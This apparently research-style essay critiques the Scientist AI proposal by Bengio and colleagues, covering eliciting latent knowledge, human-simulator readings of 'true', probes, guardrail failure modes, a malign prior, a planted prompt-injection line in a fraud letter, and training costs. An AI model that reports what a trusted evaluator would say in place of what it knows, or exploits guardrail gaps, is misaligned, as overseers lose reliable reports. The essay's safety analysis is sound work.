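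The low figures fit a network that can say what Darwin would say while keeping a separate record of what it otherwise treats as true. But a model that gives in to any objection would also abandon most of its claims when challenged, so the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The test of later reasoning avoids this problem, and in that test the character's beliefs still had some influence in about a third of cases. The results for the more thorough method suggest that the separation weakens when a model trains long enough as one character. A Predictor's training would be very different, because it would use labelled text from millions of different people.

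For Scientist AI, the more immediate risk is that a query's context accidentally leads the Predictor to answer as a character. Suppose a user supplies 30 true facts about a Victorian naturalist and then asks how probable it is that an aether carries light. Those facts should not change the answer, but an ordinary language model might start to answer as the naturalist. The Predictor's context would describe him in the third person, which should make this less likely than in the experiment, where the model had already been answering in the first person. Whether it happens will also be easy to test once a Predictor exists.

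### An experiment that would test the labels directly

None of these researchers trained a network to return the probability that a statement is true, or to estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. An experiment could do both without a frontier model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw their effect in a model with one billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch at a university.

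The experimenters could invent a world of several thousand towns, companies and people, so that they know every right answer. They would then generate text about it from sources with different motives and degrees of accuracy, and convert the text into communication acts. For half of the subjects, the data would also include verified records in factual syntax. For the other half, the data would include only what the sources said, including some false claims that every source repeats.

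If the network respects the labels, its answers about the unverified subjects should depend on how accurate the same sources were on the verified ones, and further copies of a claim should hardly change those answers. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims typically took hold in Llama after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If the new network's answers also favoured a claim more as the number of labelled copies grew, the network would be absorbing the claim despite the labels. Training a second network on the same records, without forcing the truth of each claim into its explanations, would show how much of any success came from that rule and how much from the labels alone.

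## Whether "X is true" comes to mean what a trusted speaker would say

A network could avoid giving factual answers as a vendor, quack or Victorian naturalist and still answer as a character, one that resembles a careful encyclopedia. Such a speaker would also assert nearly every record in factual syntax, so the Predictor could learn to treat that syntax as the label of one more source, the most reliable in the dataset.

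The most serious objection to the proposal is that "X is true" could come to mean what a trusted speaker would say, even if a Predictor kept it perfectly separate from "someone wrote X". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin explained that the model is trained on both categories of text from the beginning and so won't blur the line between them. That may be right, but keeping the categories separate doesn't ensure that "X is true" has the right meaning.

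### The stolen diamond

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The video would still show a diamond, even though the system may have worked out that the real one is gone.

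The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is there, so they train it to answer questions using cases in which they know the answer. It could learn to do this in two ways. A *direct translator* reports what the system takes to be the case. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever the owners can tell which answer is correct, and the owners can train only on those cases. They differ over the thief's picture, where the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

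More training cases of the same kind don't help. If the owners sometimes mislabel a case, adding more makes things worse, because the human simulator predicts the wrong label and the direct translator doesn't.

In Scientist AI, the anchors serve as the cases with known answers. They are better than people's opinions because an instrument's reading can differ from what everyone believes. But an anchor distinguishes "X is true" from "a trusted speaker would say X" only if that speaker would have got it wrong.

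### Eighty-one bits

Suppose the data contain 1,000 anchored claims, and the best experts are wrong about 10 of them. One possible Predictor reports expert opinion with 99% confidence. Another reports the truth with certainty. We can compare them by counting bits. A hypothesis that gives probability $p$ to what turns out to be the case pays $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for it, so the Predictor that reports the truth pays nothing. The Predictor that reports expert opinion pays

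$$990\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 10\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 14.4 + 66.4 \approx 81 \text{ bits}.$$

A prior that favours short descriptions, like the one Bengio and colleagues have in mind, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description. So the expert-opinion hypothesis still ends up more probable than the truth hypothesis if its description is more than 81 bits shorter. That is a small difference, since ten characters of ordinary computer text take up 80 bits.

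The ten claims on which the experts erred account for 66 of the 81 bits. Ten more such claims would add another 66 bits, while a thousand more on which the experts were right would add only about 14. If the experts had been right about everything, the Predictor that reports their opinion could have done so with certainty and incurred no penalty. Collecting even a million uncontroversial facts would therefore do little to penalize this Predictor unless the anchors also included claims on which experts erred.

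Anchors that separate truth from what a trusted speaker would say are scarce because experts correct their mistakes. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. That finding counts against reading "X is true" as "what a doctor in 1975 would say", but not as "what an encyclopedia would say today", because encyclopedias now include it. To get new anchors, developers could ask experts to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them.

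Even with these anchors, a network could follow expert opinion and memorize the ten exceptions. Picking out ten claims from a thousand takes about 78 bits, slightly less than the penalty for the mistakes. The full human simulator, unlike the experts, imitates someone who has seen the measurements and agrees with all 1,000 anchors, so it incurs no penalty. Training can then favor the truth over that person's opinion only if the truth is simpler to represent.

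The difference would matter most for LawZero's guardrail. Suppose an AI agent proposes a software change with a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to find. A Predictor that reports what a trusted reviewer would say will clear the change, even if its network contains enough information to identify the flaw.

### Can the rest of the data fix the meaning?

The main reply from Bengio and colleagues is *semantic anchoring*. The Predictor must use the statement "the supplement prevents migraine" to help explain many records, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by many authors. Bengio and colleagues expect a wrong reading of the statement to fit some of these records but not all of them together.

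Most of these constraints don't rule out the example, because a careful encyclopedia gives the same answer in French as in English and however the question is phrased, and it seldom contradicts itself. Consistency does rule out an opinion poll as the speaker, though not a single sensible person. If two of three experts believe A and two believe B, but only one believes both, a Predictor that reported the majority view would call A true, B true and "A and B" false, and the training objective would penalize that inconsistency.

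Measurements are more useful. Suppose each of the ten expert mistakes implies twenty other claims that measurements contradict. The experts are then wrong about 210 of 1,200 claims. The Predictor that reports their opinion would have a loss of about 800 bits instead of 81, even after lowering its confidence to match their error rate. However, experts tend to abandon a belief once twenty measurements have contradicted it, so the mistakes that survive are mostly those with few measured consequences.

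Bengio and colleagues also argue from compression. The same words express a claim in factual syntax and inside a quotation, so the shortest description of the data should use one representation for both. A hidden second meaning would lengthen the description, so it would have to improve predictions enough to compensate. In the example it makes predictions worse, so it could be preferred only if it gave a shorter description.

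There is good reason to think that "X is true" often won't come to mean what a trusted speaker would say. If experts learn about the world by observing it, the Predictor has to estimate what is true before it can predict what they would say, and it can report that estimate directly. This is the best reply to the objection that I can construct from the proposal's premises. It works well for earthquakes and drug doses, but badly where experts mainly repeat one another, because the Predictor can then predict their opinions without estimating the truth.

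Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised a further difficulty for arguments from simplicity. The instructions for translating an AI system's picture of the world into our words get longer as that picture departs from ours, while the instructions for simulating a person stay the same length. Bengio and colleagues would answer that their system states its latent variables in natural language from the start, so there is nothing to translate, but this holds only for what the system can put into words.

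Their third argument is that language is *compositional*, meaning that a sentence's meaning depends on its parts. A Predictor that has learned "supplement", "prevents" and the factual marker elsewhere can interpret a new combination of them. But it can apply the reading "what a trusted speaker would say about this" to new sentences just as easily. Compositionality lets the Predictor extend whichever reading it has learned to new subjects, and it does not change the 81 bits.

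### What the authors concede

Bengio and colleagues write that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer does make some reasoning explicit, and an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion produces inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. They grant that the network might still encode beliefs that it can't express as statements. In the software example, the Explainer might list "a reviewer tested the change" and "the tests passed", and every probability could be consistent with a verdict of "safe".

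They also argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a dangerous Predictor would need many coordinated errors and such Predictors are rare. They imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 10,000 messages before serious harm results. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

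A misreading would mean that the Predictor's errors are no longer independent. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that training teaches the Predictor to read "this message harms the user" as "an expert would say that this message harms the user". If experts would miss the harm in all 10,000 messages, that single misreading causes every error, so the chance that the Predictor gets all 10,000 wrong is at least one in a thousand. This can happen even if the Predictor has no goal, as long as an agent on the other side of the guardrail has found something experts overlook.

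In his 2025 talk, Bengio makes the narrower claim that the system may withhold what it knows but won't be confidently wrong about what can be deduced. The Predictor in the 81-bit example would also violate this claim, because it is 99% confident about ten falsehoods. The formal paper contains a proof that such confident errors become rare, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people actually ask. Anyone who raises this objection disputes that assumption or doubts that the posterior itself has the right meaning.

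A Bayesian system could also hedge between the two readings, and Bengio and colleagues want it to treat unclear meanings as uncertainty. Hedging helps only when the readings are nearly tied. If expert opinion is 75 bits simpler than the truth, the truthful reading gets about 98% of the posterior, but at 87 bits it gets about 1%, and the system will confidently report expert opinion.

### The impossibility theorem

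*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains the strongest formal result on the subject. Francis Rhys Ward, one of its two lead authors, also co-wrote the formal paper on Scientist AI.

They represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram includes the system's answers and the scores those answers get in training. In one example, a system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can score an answer about temperature against the report, but the score can't depend directly on sunshine, because nobody has recorded whether the sun was shining. The system may still be able to guess the sunshine from the other readings. Its answer is *honest* if it gives the value that its own model of the world makes most probable, even if that guess is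 mistaken.

Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator, who compares each answer with their own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that answers with whatever the evaluator believes, which generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that aren't people. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.
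- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that it is *indifferent* between systems that perform optimally in training.

The second result holds because "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" earn the same score on every training case, so both are optimal in training. They give different answers only where the evaluator is wrong. A training procedure that doesn't favour one optimal system over another may return either. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or broken. A system trained on these labels might learn to recognize broken code or to predict the engineer's label, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a bug that the engineer would miss.

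Something similar to the first result can happen with the 1,000 anchors. Suppose the people who verify them make the same mistakes as the experts on five of the ten disputed claims. The labels then disagree with the experts on five claims and with the truth on the other five, so both readings fit equally well and the 81-bit advantage disappears. With a sixth shared mistake, the labels fit the experts' views better than the truth.

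Several of the theorems' simplifying assumptions make the problem easier. They assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. The first theorem also requires that answers affect only the score. The second shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

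Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI, but they don't work through the design. Training on fixed data doesn't avoid the problem, because the engineer's labels could also be a fixed dataset. Consequence invariance doesn't avoid it either, because a network can learn to predict an evaluator without taking the effects of its answers into account. A smaller mismatch is that their systems assert a single answer, while the Predictor returns a probability. They note that their definition of honesty would need to be adapted for this.

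The two papers differ on the condition of indifference. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the posterior minimizes, on every query, including queries about things nobody can observe. Training that met this requirement would not be indifferent between the truth and the evaluator's opinion, even if both fitted every record. The second theorem therefore doesn't rule out Scientist AI. But if the records can't separate the two readings, the prior has to, just as it has to choose between a set of honest sources and their mirror image. Bengio and colleagues still face the question from the 81-bit example of whether their prior makes the truth simpler than a trusted speaker's opinion.

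### Looking for truth inside a network

According to its abstract, the impossibility paper's result covers only training that depends solely on a system's behaviour. Researchers could instead examine a network's internal activity for what the network represents as true, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes this activity as input.

Collin Burns and three co-authors tried this without any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the network's activity for both. After subtracting the average activity for each ending, they fitted a probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimizing

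$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the formula doesn't single out truth, because any yes-or-no property of a question can make both terms zero. One such property is whether someone called Alice would say yes. Both terms are zero if $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Whether a simple probe can find a given property depends on how prominently the network represents it. When the researchers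 added Alice's opinion to film reviews, probes tended to pick up her opinion instead of the review's real sentiment.

This bears directly on Scientist AI, whose training is supposed to work by removing inconsistencies. Alice's opinions can be as consistent as the truth.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi et al., 2023) proposes that language models can tell true from false because truthful writers share features, which a model can learn to recognize and represent as a truthful *persona*. In the experiments, a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model produced it, and training on true answers made models more truthful on unrelated topics. Joshi and colleagues also trained models on invented arithmetic written by reliable and unreliable agents. Truthfulness carried over to new cases when the same agents tended to be reliable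 throughout, which gave the model a kind of reliable speaker to recognize.

If they are right, "true" inside ordinary models already means roughly "what the reliable sort of person says", as the objection predicts. But an ordinary model never has to estimate separately whether a claim is true, so it has little to learn from besides what such people say. The Predictor does have to, because its explanations must include whether each asserted claim is true. Nobody has tested whether that requirement changes the result.

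Alex Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Even when the models gave Bob's wrong answers, probes with access to some correct labels could usually recover the right ones from the middle of the network. The best method closed 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

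All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew. On such questions the truth and the best human opinion are the same, so a probe that finds one has also found the other. The results show that researchers can sometimes separate truth from Alice's or Bob's opinion, but not that they can separate it from what a careful encyclopedia would contain.

### Minimal pairs

Bengio and colleagues propose testing what the Predictor has learned with *minimal pairs*, which are queries that differ in a single respect. A Predictor that reports a trusted speaker's opinion would probably pass most of them:

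| Test | Example | Would a trusted-speaker Predictor pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual syntax against a communication act | "The supplement prevents migraine" and "A vendor wrote that the supplement prevents migraine" | Yes, because the trusted speaker isn't a vendor |
| Paraphrase and translation | The same claim in English and in French | Yes |
| Contradiction and entailment | "The supplement prevents migraine" and "No supplement prevents migraine" | Yes, if the speaker is consistent |
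| Subjects that the data cover mostly through communication acts | A claim about why a medieval king went to war | Probably, because the speaker has views on history too |

These tests are still worth running because they would catch a Predictor that had gone back to imitating ordinary writers, and because a consistency test is harder to pass than it looks. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained to recognize true statements often failed on the negations of similar statements.

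In his talk, Bengio also suggested checking the meaning of the latent statements against what a normal language model would say. This could reveal that a statement had taken on a strange meaning. It would not reveal that "X is true" had come to mean "a trusted speaker would say X", because that speaker's answers should match a good language model's very closely.

A pair that could catch one has to use a claim on which the speaker is wrong, and the Predictor must have enough evidence to get it right. Without that evidence, a truthful Predictor would reasonably agree with the experts. Mathematics offers some good cases. In 1769, Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. It stood until 1966, when a computer search by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

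$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Developers could train a Predictor on text from before 1966, supply this equation as a program's output, and ask for the probability that the conjecture is true. They would also ask for the probability that a number theorist who hadn't seen the output would call the conjecture true. The first probability should be almost zero, while the second could be quite high. If both were high, factual syntax would mean little more to the Predictor than what number theorists say.

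A Predictor could still pass by imitating a number theorist who had seen the output. Developers can rule out less informed speakers one at a time this way, but each pair needs a claim that somebody has already checked.

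## Other ways a modelled agent can still shape the answer

Even if factual syntax works as intended, so that a query about X returns the probability that X is true, the Predictor still has to model many people who want things. In his summary of the Bengio interview, Wiblin compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. That may be an accurate description of the Predictor, but the people it models, unlike the weather, often choose their words to mislead readers.

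### One letter, three answers

Victor Hale, an invented fraudster, writes to retired teachers that his Corvane Fund is sound. The contextualized record is that he wrote this. A user gives the Predictor the letter as context and submits three statements (all the numbers about Hale are invented):

| Statement | Probability | Where Hale's aims enter |
|---|---|---|
| The letter goes on to demand payment by a deadline. | 0.90 | He wants money, and the Predictor has to work out what someone with that aim writes next. |
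| The fund is sound. | 0.09 | His aims help to explain why he wrote the letter, which makes the letter poor evidence for the fund. |
| A teacher who reads the letter will send money. | 0.04 | He chose his words to make this happen, so the number rises with his skill. |

The second number comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all such funds are sound, and promoters of unsound funds are ten times as likely to send a letter like this one. Hale's letter then lowers the odds that the fund is sound from 1:1 to 1:10, or a probability of 0.09, even though he wants this number to be high.

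Hale might add a line telling any AI system that reads the letter to rate the fund as sound. This is *prompt injection*, planting instructions in a text for an AI system to obey. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection, because the Predictor receives the line as something Hale wrote. Honest promoters have little reason to write such a line, so its presence should lower the probability further.

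The third answer is different because Hale's skill at manipulation makes it larger, even though it is a correct answer to a factual question.

### Questions whose true answers contain a plan

Hale could use the third query himself. He writes 300 drafts, asks how likely a teacher is to pay after reading each one, and posts the draft with the highest probability. If one draft in a hundred would persuade 10% of readers, he has a 95% chance of having written at least one such draft. Every answer is true and the Predictor has no stake in how Hale uses it, but his drafts and its answers together make an effective system for committing fraud.

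A commenter on the forum post announcing the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues made a similar point, that a chess program that only classifies moves by quality becomes a player once someone uses its outputs to choose moves. Another participant replied that training still matters, because a system trained on the outcomes it causes over long periods is far more likely to become a dangerous agent than one trained only on its answers. Both points seem right. Someone with a harmful plan might still find the Predictor their most useful tool, even if it contains no scheming agent.

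In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal and telling it the result of each action. They call for technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this.

LawZero's March 2026 overview proposes barring public users from asking such questions about agents. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that this rule and the restriction to factual syntax could be enough for a safe public interface. Another copy of the system would filter out forbidden queries and any others whose answers are likely to cause significant harm.

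The rule would stop Hale from testing his drafts, but it would also stop a bank from finding out which letters to warn its customers about. Some plans don't mention an agent at all. "Heating these two compounds together produces LSD" is a claim about chemistry, and a user who tests enough similar claims can assemble a recipe. Only the harm filter could catch that. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI filtering prompts for a more powerful AI can't reliably block all the harmful ones.

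The guardrail also has to take more than one query into account at a time. An answer about a single draft barely changes how much money Hale will steal, so it could easily pass. The guardrail's formal definition allows its context to include earlier queries but doesn't require it. Without them, the guardrail would treat each of the 300 drafts as if it were the only one.

LawZero's planned guardrail for other companies' AI agents can't follow the public rule, because the people running it will constantly have to ask it what those agents' actions will cause. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the programme, concludes that no theorem about training can ensure that people don't build an agent around the Predictor, and that preventing this is a matter of governance.

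### An Explainer that argues for one side

The Predictor's slower answer averages over statements that the Explainer has written, and the Explainer might write like an advocate. For the Corvane Fund, it could propose that an outside firm audits the accounts and that the managers have invested their own savings, but leave out anything unfavourable.

Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, but say this doesn't matter as long as a neutral component evaluates them. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

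There is a good mathematical reason to think this protects the number. The Explainer can bring up the audit, but the Predictor decides how probable the audit is and also counts the case in which there wasn't one. Suppose it gives the audit a probability of 0.6, and the fund a probability of 0.13 of being sound with an audit and 0.03 without. The average is

$$0.6 \times 0.13 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.09,$$

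which is the same as before. If the Predictor's probabilities are all consistent with one another, any list of statements gives the same average, so a one-sided list can't change the answer. A person reading the same argument might simply accept that there was an audit and settle on 0.13.

A real Predictor won't be perfectly consistent, so the choice of statements will matter somewhat. Suppose the Explainer raises twenty considerations, and for each one the Predictor's error multiplies the odds that the fund is sound by 1.1. Together, the errors multiply the odds by 6.7 and raise the answer from 0.09 to 0.40. If errors of the same size went in random directions, they would typically change the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

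Bengio and colleagues rely on training to remove such inconsistencies, which is a reason to expect the errors to shrink. Whether the Explainer exploits the errors that remain depends on how developers train it. Rewarding it for helping to predict the records gives it no incentive to favour the fund, but it might do so if they reward it for writing explanations that users like.

The paper allows the system to return the Explainer's statements with the number as an explanation, so users may also read them. A list of reassuring statements could leave a teacher more confident in the fund than 9% justifies. The formal guardrail rule covers only the effect of releasing the number, so developers would need to extend it to the statements. They could also print the Predictor's probability beside each one.

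### True statements that mislead

Hale might do better by saying only true things. Suppose his letter says that the Corvane Fund has beaten the market six years in a row, and published prices confirm it. He doesn't mention that he started 64 funds and closed each of the others after it had a bad year.

Suppose a sound fund beats the market in 80% of years and an unsound one in 50%. The chance of beating the market six years in a row is then 26% for a sound fund and 1.6% for an unsound one. The likelihood ratio is about 17, which raises the probability that the fund is sound from 0.09 to 0.63.

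But Hale runs all his funds the same way and would have advertised whichever one did best, so the ratio should use the chance that at least one of the 64 would win six years in a row. This is almost certain if the funds are sound, but 64% likely even if they are all unsound. The correct ratio is therefore about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 0.14.

Attribution doesn't determine which calculation the Predictor should use. Even when Hale did write the sentence and the sentence is true, the Predictor still has to infer why he wrote about this fund and what he left out. Labelling the sentence as a communication act helps a little, because it identifies someone who had a reason for choosing what to write. A factual observation may not identify anyone, since the paper requires source metadata only for communication acts. If the pipeline takes its prices from a database that drops closed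 funds, the dataset will contain six years of accurate measurements with no sign that anyone selected them.

An ideal posterior could correct for Hale's choice if it gave enough weight to the possibility that he had closed other funds. It would use the framework's variables that represent which statements entered the dataset. Bengio and colleagues believe it would be hard to select data so as to steer the deployed posterior, especially after contextualization. But Hale selects facts to fool retired teachers, and the same selection could make the Predictor's answer wrong without his intending it.

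The context of a query can mislead in the same way. Suppose an AI agent that manages pensions asks the guardrail to approve a purchase of Corvane shares and cites the six-year record as its reason. If the scaffold enters the record in factual syntax, the Predictor conditions on the record being true, with no indication that the agent chose to include it. If the scaffold enters "the agent reported that the fund has beaten the market for six years", the Predictor's answer can take into account why the agent picked that fact. The paper's rule that newly imported documents must go through contextualization favours the second form.

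Neither form includes the missing information about the closed funds. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. Here, someone other than the agent could check how many funds Hale had started.

### A schemer in the best explanation

Sometimes the best explanation of the data does include a hidden schemer. Favourable reviews, an auditor's letter and a charity's endorsement might make the most sense if Hale arranged them all. The Predictor should then give this explanation a high probability, which raises the worry that his aims could shape its answers.

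Bengio and colleagues reply in an appendix that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one, because conditioning on data gives it no aims for its own outputs. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by querying the system's explanations. It would also make the system more cautious, because a model that includes Hale and his methods predicts that savers will lose money. That prediction raises the estimate of harm and makes the guardrail more likely to withhold approval.

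This is a good reply when the records reveal the schemer. But suppose Hale has paid every investor on time for six years and plans to disappear in the seventh. An honest manager would have left the same records, so they don't change the odds between the two explanations. If the prior odds of such a plan were 1 to 19, the guardrail still estimates a 5% risk of theft. But if describing the plan takes 20 extra bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives it odds of about one in a million. The guardrail would then probably approve the purchase, and the savers would lose their money even though the posterior was honest in the paper's sense.

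A much stranger version of this problem is often called the malign prior. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Paul Christiano considered a prior over all computer programs that favours short ones. Some short programs might describe worlds with intelligent beings who realize that somebody is using this prior to make decisions. Those beings could make their world reproduce our data accurately, so that the program describing it gains weight, and then change the program's predictions when an important decision comes up.

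The reply about caution doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a model containing a malicious agent also predicts the harm that agent does. The model here would match every past record but predict little harm when the guardrail queries it. Because it fits the past data, only the prior can count against it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that models able to support a difficult harmful plan should make up a small part of the space, since most models lack the necessary coordination. They present this as an intuition behind their later assumptions and don't prove it. Nobody has exhibited a malign model of this kind, so it is hard to say how seriously to take the worry.

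A related objection to the 2025 proposal, from a forum commenter, is that a sufficiently intelligent system might be able to choose among several world models that all fit the data but give different, fully consistent answers, without our being able to tell. The exact posterior averages over the models according to their probabilities, so it involves no such choice. But a trained network only approximates that average and could give one model too much weight. Bengio and colleagues count any such error as a deviation from the posterior, and they rely on their safety theorem to show that dangerous deviations are unlikely.

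### What the safety theorem proves

To apply the theorem, developers specify a harmful event, such as Hale's fund taking more than $10 million from savers. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers.

With Predictors sorted into bands by their training score, let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. At every step of training,

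$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose that in each band, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. Then after training, at most one in a million is dangerous in each band. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most one in a million.

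The proof doesn't use contextualization, so the same argument would apply to a chatbot trained on raw letters from fraudsters, with its own values for the two quantities. If its training could make dangerous networks a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative. The theorem is useful only if both quantities are small, and nobody has measured either.

The paper's argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small is geometric. Suppose there are a million possible queries, of which 10,000 bear on the harm. If a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in this million-dimensional space, about 1% of its total squared error will fall on those 10,000 queries. According to a formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that at least 10% falls there is below $10^{-31{,}000}$.

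Real errors don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that take up a large part of a band. A general tendency to believe confident writing about money might be one such direction, since it would cause the same mistake on every letter Hale sends.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm instead of the harm that occurs. If Hale's choice of true facts makes the posterior underestimate harm, a Predictor that approves his fund may not count as dangerous, even if savers lose a lot of money. The authors say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

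*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a similar criticism of a 2025 theorem by Bengio and others. That theorem assumes that a correct theory of the world is among the system's hypotheses, and the note argues that checking this is about as hard as establishing safety. The proof of the 2026 theorem doesn't need the assumption, but only because it uses the posterior to determine what is dangerous.

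### What contextualization adds to the safety case

Contextualization matters for other parts of the argument, starting with the training target. Suppose Hale's statement that the fund is sound and a regulator's statement that it isn't both enter the dataset as facts. They can't both be true, so the dataset has a probability of zero, and the posterior is undefined because Bayes' rule divides by that probability. If the statements are entered as communication acts instead, the dataset can contain both without contradiction, and the Predictor can estimate who is right.

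Contextualization also lets the guardrail check whether savers will lose money, whereas an ordinary language model might answer with what Hale would say. This supports a simpler result in the paper's appendix, that a Predictor close enough to the posterior is about as safe as the posterior when both are behind the same guardrail. The result doesn't need a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it does need the Predictor to be accurate, and the authors' argument for accuracy starts from contextualized data.

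Contextualization might also help keep $C_{\text{bad}}$ small. Training on raw letters rewards a network for continuing them as Hale would, so it directly rewards skill at fraud. The Predictor needs some of the same skill to predict his letters, but its objective penalizes it when Hale's aims distort its answer about whether the fund is sound. Bengio and colleagues argue for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ mainly from consequence invariance, and they don't estimate how much contextualization would reduce it.

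## What the separation costs in data and computation

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model, since only the objective and the processing of the data would differ. LawZero does not appear to have published a measured cost, so we have to estimate each part. (Figures below that aren't credited to a source are illustrative.)

### Rewriting the text

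Suppose a contextualizer with 8 billion parameters reads 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and writes 15 trillion tokens of records. The records are longer because each one has to name a source, a venue and a date. A network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so the rewriting takes

$$2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (25\times10^{12}) = 4\times10^{23} \text{ operations}.$$

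Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on the original 10 trillion tokens would take about $4.2\times10^{24}$ operations. Rewriting the text into records takes roughly a tenth of that. The records increase the total to 15 trillion tokens, which adds $2.1\times10^{24}$ operations to training, about five times as many as the rewriting takes. Developers could therefore save more computation by giving each source a short code than by finding a more efficient contextualizer.

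AI companies already rewrite text on a large scale. The training corpus that Dan Su and colleagues at Nvidia described in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) includes 1.9 trillion tokens written by language models, mainly one with 12 billion parameters. By the same formula, writing that much text with such a model takes about $5\times10^{22}$ operations, an eighth of the estimate above, not counting the operations needed to read the input. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues found little further benefit from rephrasing web pages with models larger than about 3 billion parameters.

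An 8-billion-parameter contextualizer may still be too small. A rephrased page can be good training text even if it credits a remark to the wrong person, but a communication act with the wrong speaker is a false record. Rewriting the text with a 70-billion-parameter contextualizer would take $3.5\times10^{24}$ operations, nearly as many as training the model on the original text.

Counting operations also understates how long rewriting takes, because a model writes one token at a time and leaves much of the chip idle. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) reported that generating 85 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 25,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 4.4 million GPU-hours. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on the original text would take about 9 million GPU-hours on the same chips at 40% of their peak speed, so the rewriting would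 take nearly half as long as the training. Newer chips and software generate text faster, and the share today is probably between a tenth and a half.

A better design would have the contextualizer output only labels, such as "characters 210 to 340, spoken by Ruth Adler", instead of regenerating the text. An ordinary program could then copy the passage into a record, which would preserve the original wording. With 2 trillion tokens of labels, the operation count falls by about half, and the slow part of the work falls by much more.

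### Explaining the records

The rewriting estimate leaves out the work of explaining the records during training, which could be the largest cost of all.

Suppose a record averages 30 tokens, its explanation consists of eight statements of 20 tokens each, and the Explainer is as large as the Predictor. Training the Predictor on the record alone takes $6 \times 30 = 180$ operations per parameter. Writing the explanation takes $2 \times 160 = 320$, and training the Predictor on the eight statements takes another $6 \times 160 = 960$. Writing and training on the explanation therefore takes about seven times as many operations as training on the record, even with only one explanation per record and without training the Explainer.

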